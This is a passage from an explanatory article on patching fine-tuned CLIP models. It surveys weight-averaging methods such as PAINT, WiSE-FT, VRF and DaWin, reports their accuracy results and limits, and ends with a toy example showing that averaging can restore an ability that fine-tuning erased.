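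Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) ran a larger set of experiments in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. Their method, PAINT, freezes the text head during fine-tuning and averages only the image encoder's weights, so the model can still classify anything that has a name. They choose α using held-out images from the new task and from one task the model should keep, usually ImageNet.

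PAINT raised a ViT-L/14's accuracy by 15 to 60 points on nine tasks where CLIP is weak, including traffic signs, house numbers and satellite images, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. Choosing the mixing coefficient α with CIFAR-10 or Food-101 instead of ImageNet made little difference, which matters because nobody can check every task on which a model might get worse.

Early stopping, lower learning rates and penalties on weight changes offered no better trade-off between old and new tasks than changing α. Elastic weight consolidation, a penalty that protects the weights that matter most for the pretraining data, did slightly better than averaging on handwritten digits and EuroSAT but worse on the scenes in SUN397. It requires pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP, so Ilharco and colleagues tested it on an open reproduction.

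Fine-tuning on some classes often raised accuracy on others. After patching on half of EuroSAT's classes, accuracy on the other half rose from 79.9% to 87.2%. But patching on all of EuroSAT lowered accuracy on RESISC45, another set of overhead images, from 71.0% to 69.7%.

Onda and colleagues averaged the weights of an encoder from before and after they fine-tuned it on 200 bird species. In one run, fine-tuning lowered its accuracy at naming species outside the training set from 83.0% to 71.6%. Averaging with α = 0.5 raised this to 82.3%, while accuracy on the training species went from 91.1% to 91.5%. The averaged model was also better at matching the other species to descriptions of their appearance. It scored 15.1%, compared with 13.9% for the pretrained model and 13.7% for the fine-tuned one.

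### Where averaging helps less

Smaller models benefit less from PAINT than larger ones, and CLIP's ResNets benefit less than its transformers of similar size. Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the weights and features of larger models less, which may be why averaging works better for those models.

Damage can also build up over several tasks, because each round of fine-tuning starts from the previous round's averaged weights. Ilharco and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on all nine tasks in turn and measured the mean of its ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the nine. This score ended 4.6 points below the original CLIP's without averaging, and 11 points above it with averaging after each task. Training on all nine tasks together and averaging once worked better still. With this method, a single ViT-L/14 scored only 0.5 points below a set of separate specialised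 models.

Averaging can also fail when the loss rises somewhere along the path between the two models, a rise that researchers call a barrier. Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics*, found that averaging improves OOD accuracy more when there is no barrier. Smaller learning rates and training without data augmentation also gave lower OOD error. In the tiny network above, doubling both weight changes quadruples the gap between averaging weights and averaging outputs, which suggests one reason large learning rates are risky.

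In a follow-up, *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024), the first author (here spelled Abdollahpoorrostam) compared nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. For some, no average of the original and fine-tuned weights scored higher on ImageNet-A than the original CLIP. Moving one layer at a time from its original to its fine-tuned weights traced the failure to particular layers. In two of the failing models, setting a random half of the weights in those layers to zero before averaging prevented the collapse. Two models and one test set are too few to show that single layers usually cause the problem.

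None of these experiments settles how averaging behaves after very destructive fine-tuning. Xia tested averaging on a much milder run than the one at the highest learning rate, which had lost nearly all its CIFAR-100 accuracy. Repeating the test at each learning rate would show at which point averaging stops being useful.

### A different mixture for each image

A single α treats a sketch and a photograph alike, although the original CLIP is better at one and the fine-tuned model at the other. Zhu, Cui and Zhang's method, VRF, combines the two models' predictions with a different weight for each image. It first collects the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original gets wrong, and stores their features. For a new image, it measures the distance d to this set, using a near neighbour rather than the nearest one so that a single mislabelled image matters less. The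 fine-tuned model's share of the prediction is then

ω = 1 / (1 + exp((d − a)/b))

where a and b are constants chosen on ID images. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the values for the ViT-B/32, an image at distance 0.9 gives the fine-tuned model a share of 73%, and one at distance 1.6 gives it 46%. The most distant images include tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

VRF has to store and run both models, which doubles the computation for each prediction, and the search for neighbours adds about 1.8 milliseconds per image. With the fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16, VRF scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% under distribution shift, where it beat a weight average with α chosen on ImageNet by 1.2 points. But in Wortsman and colleagues' results for the same fine-tuned model, α = 0.6 gives 82.4% and 61.9%, so a single averaged network can do as well with half the computation.

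VRF has a clearer advantage on STL after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. It matched the original ViT-B/16's 98.4% accuracy, while the weight average reached 97.8% and the fine-tuned model 96.1%. When only the head has been trained, the two models share an encoder, so running both takes little extra compute. Zhu, Cui and Zhang warn that the method may fail if the original model has learned little that is relevant to the new task.

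*DaWin* (Li et al., 2024) also varies the mixture by image, but it averages weights instead of predictions. It sets α from the entropy of each model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, and needs no extra training or labels. Computing a separate average for every image would be slow, so it uses a statistical mixture model to reduce the added computation. Researchers still use plain WiSE-FT as a baseline for newer methods, as in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026).

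### Recovery and the cause of the loss

The success of averaging shows that much of the loss in ability is not necessary for learning the new task. In the ImageNet and bird experiments, a single averaged network matched the fine-tuned model on the new task and kept most or all of its accuracy elsewhere. On EuroSAT, some conflict remained, since averaging improved retention but lowered accuracy on the new task by nearly 3 points.

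Recovering an ability by averaging weights does not show that the fine-tuned model still had it, because averaging can also restore an ability that fine-tuning erased. Suppose a single encoder weight of 0.8 separates beagles from basset hounds, and only the sign of the resulting feature matters. If fine-tuning sets this weight to zero, the feature is erased. Averaging at α = 0.5 gives 0.4, and the model again classifies every dog correctly, but the information comes entirely from the original weights. If fine-tuning had instead changed the weight to −0.2, a new head could still have separated the breeds, and averaging would have given 0.3, which also restores full accuracy.

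Wortsman and colleagues made the same point with real models by averaging the original CLIP's class scores with those of an EfficientNet-B6, a network trained independently of CLIP. With the two sets of scores weighted equally, the EfficientNet's average accuracy under distribution shift rose from 62.3% to 75.9%, while its ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 86.5% to 86.2%. The EfficientNet gained more under shift than the fine-tuned CLIP, which had improved from 68.6% to 76.9% when averaged with the original, even though the EfficientNet had never had CLIP's abilities and so had none to recover.
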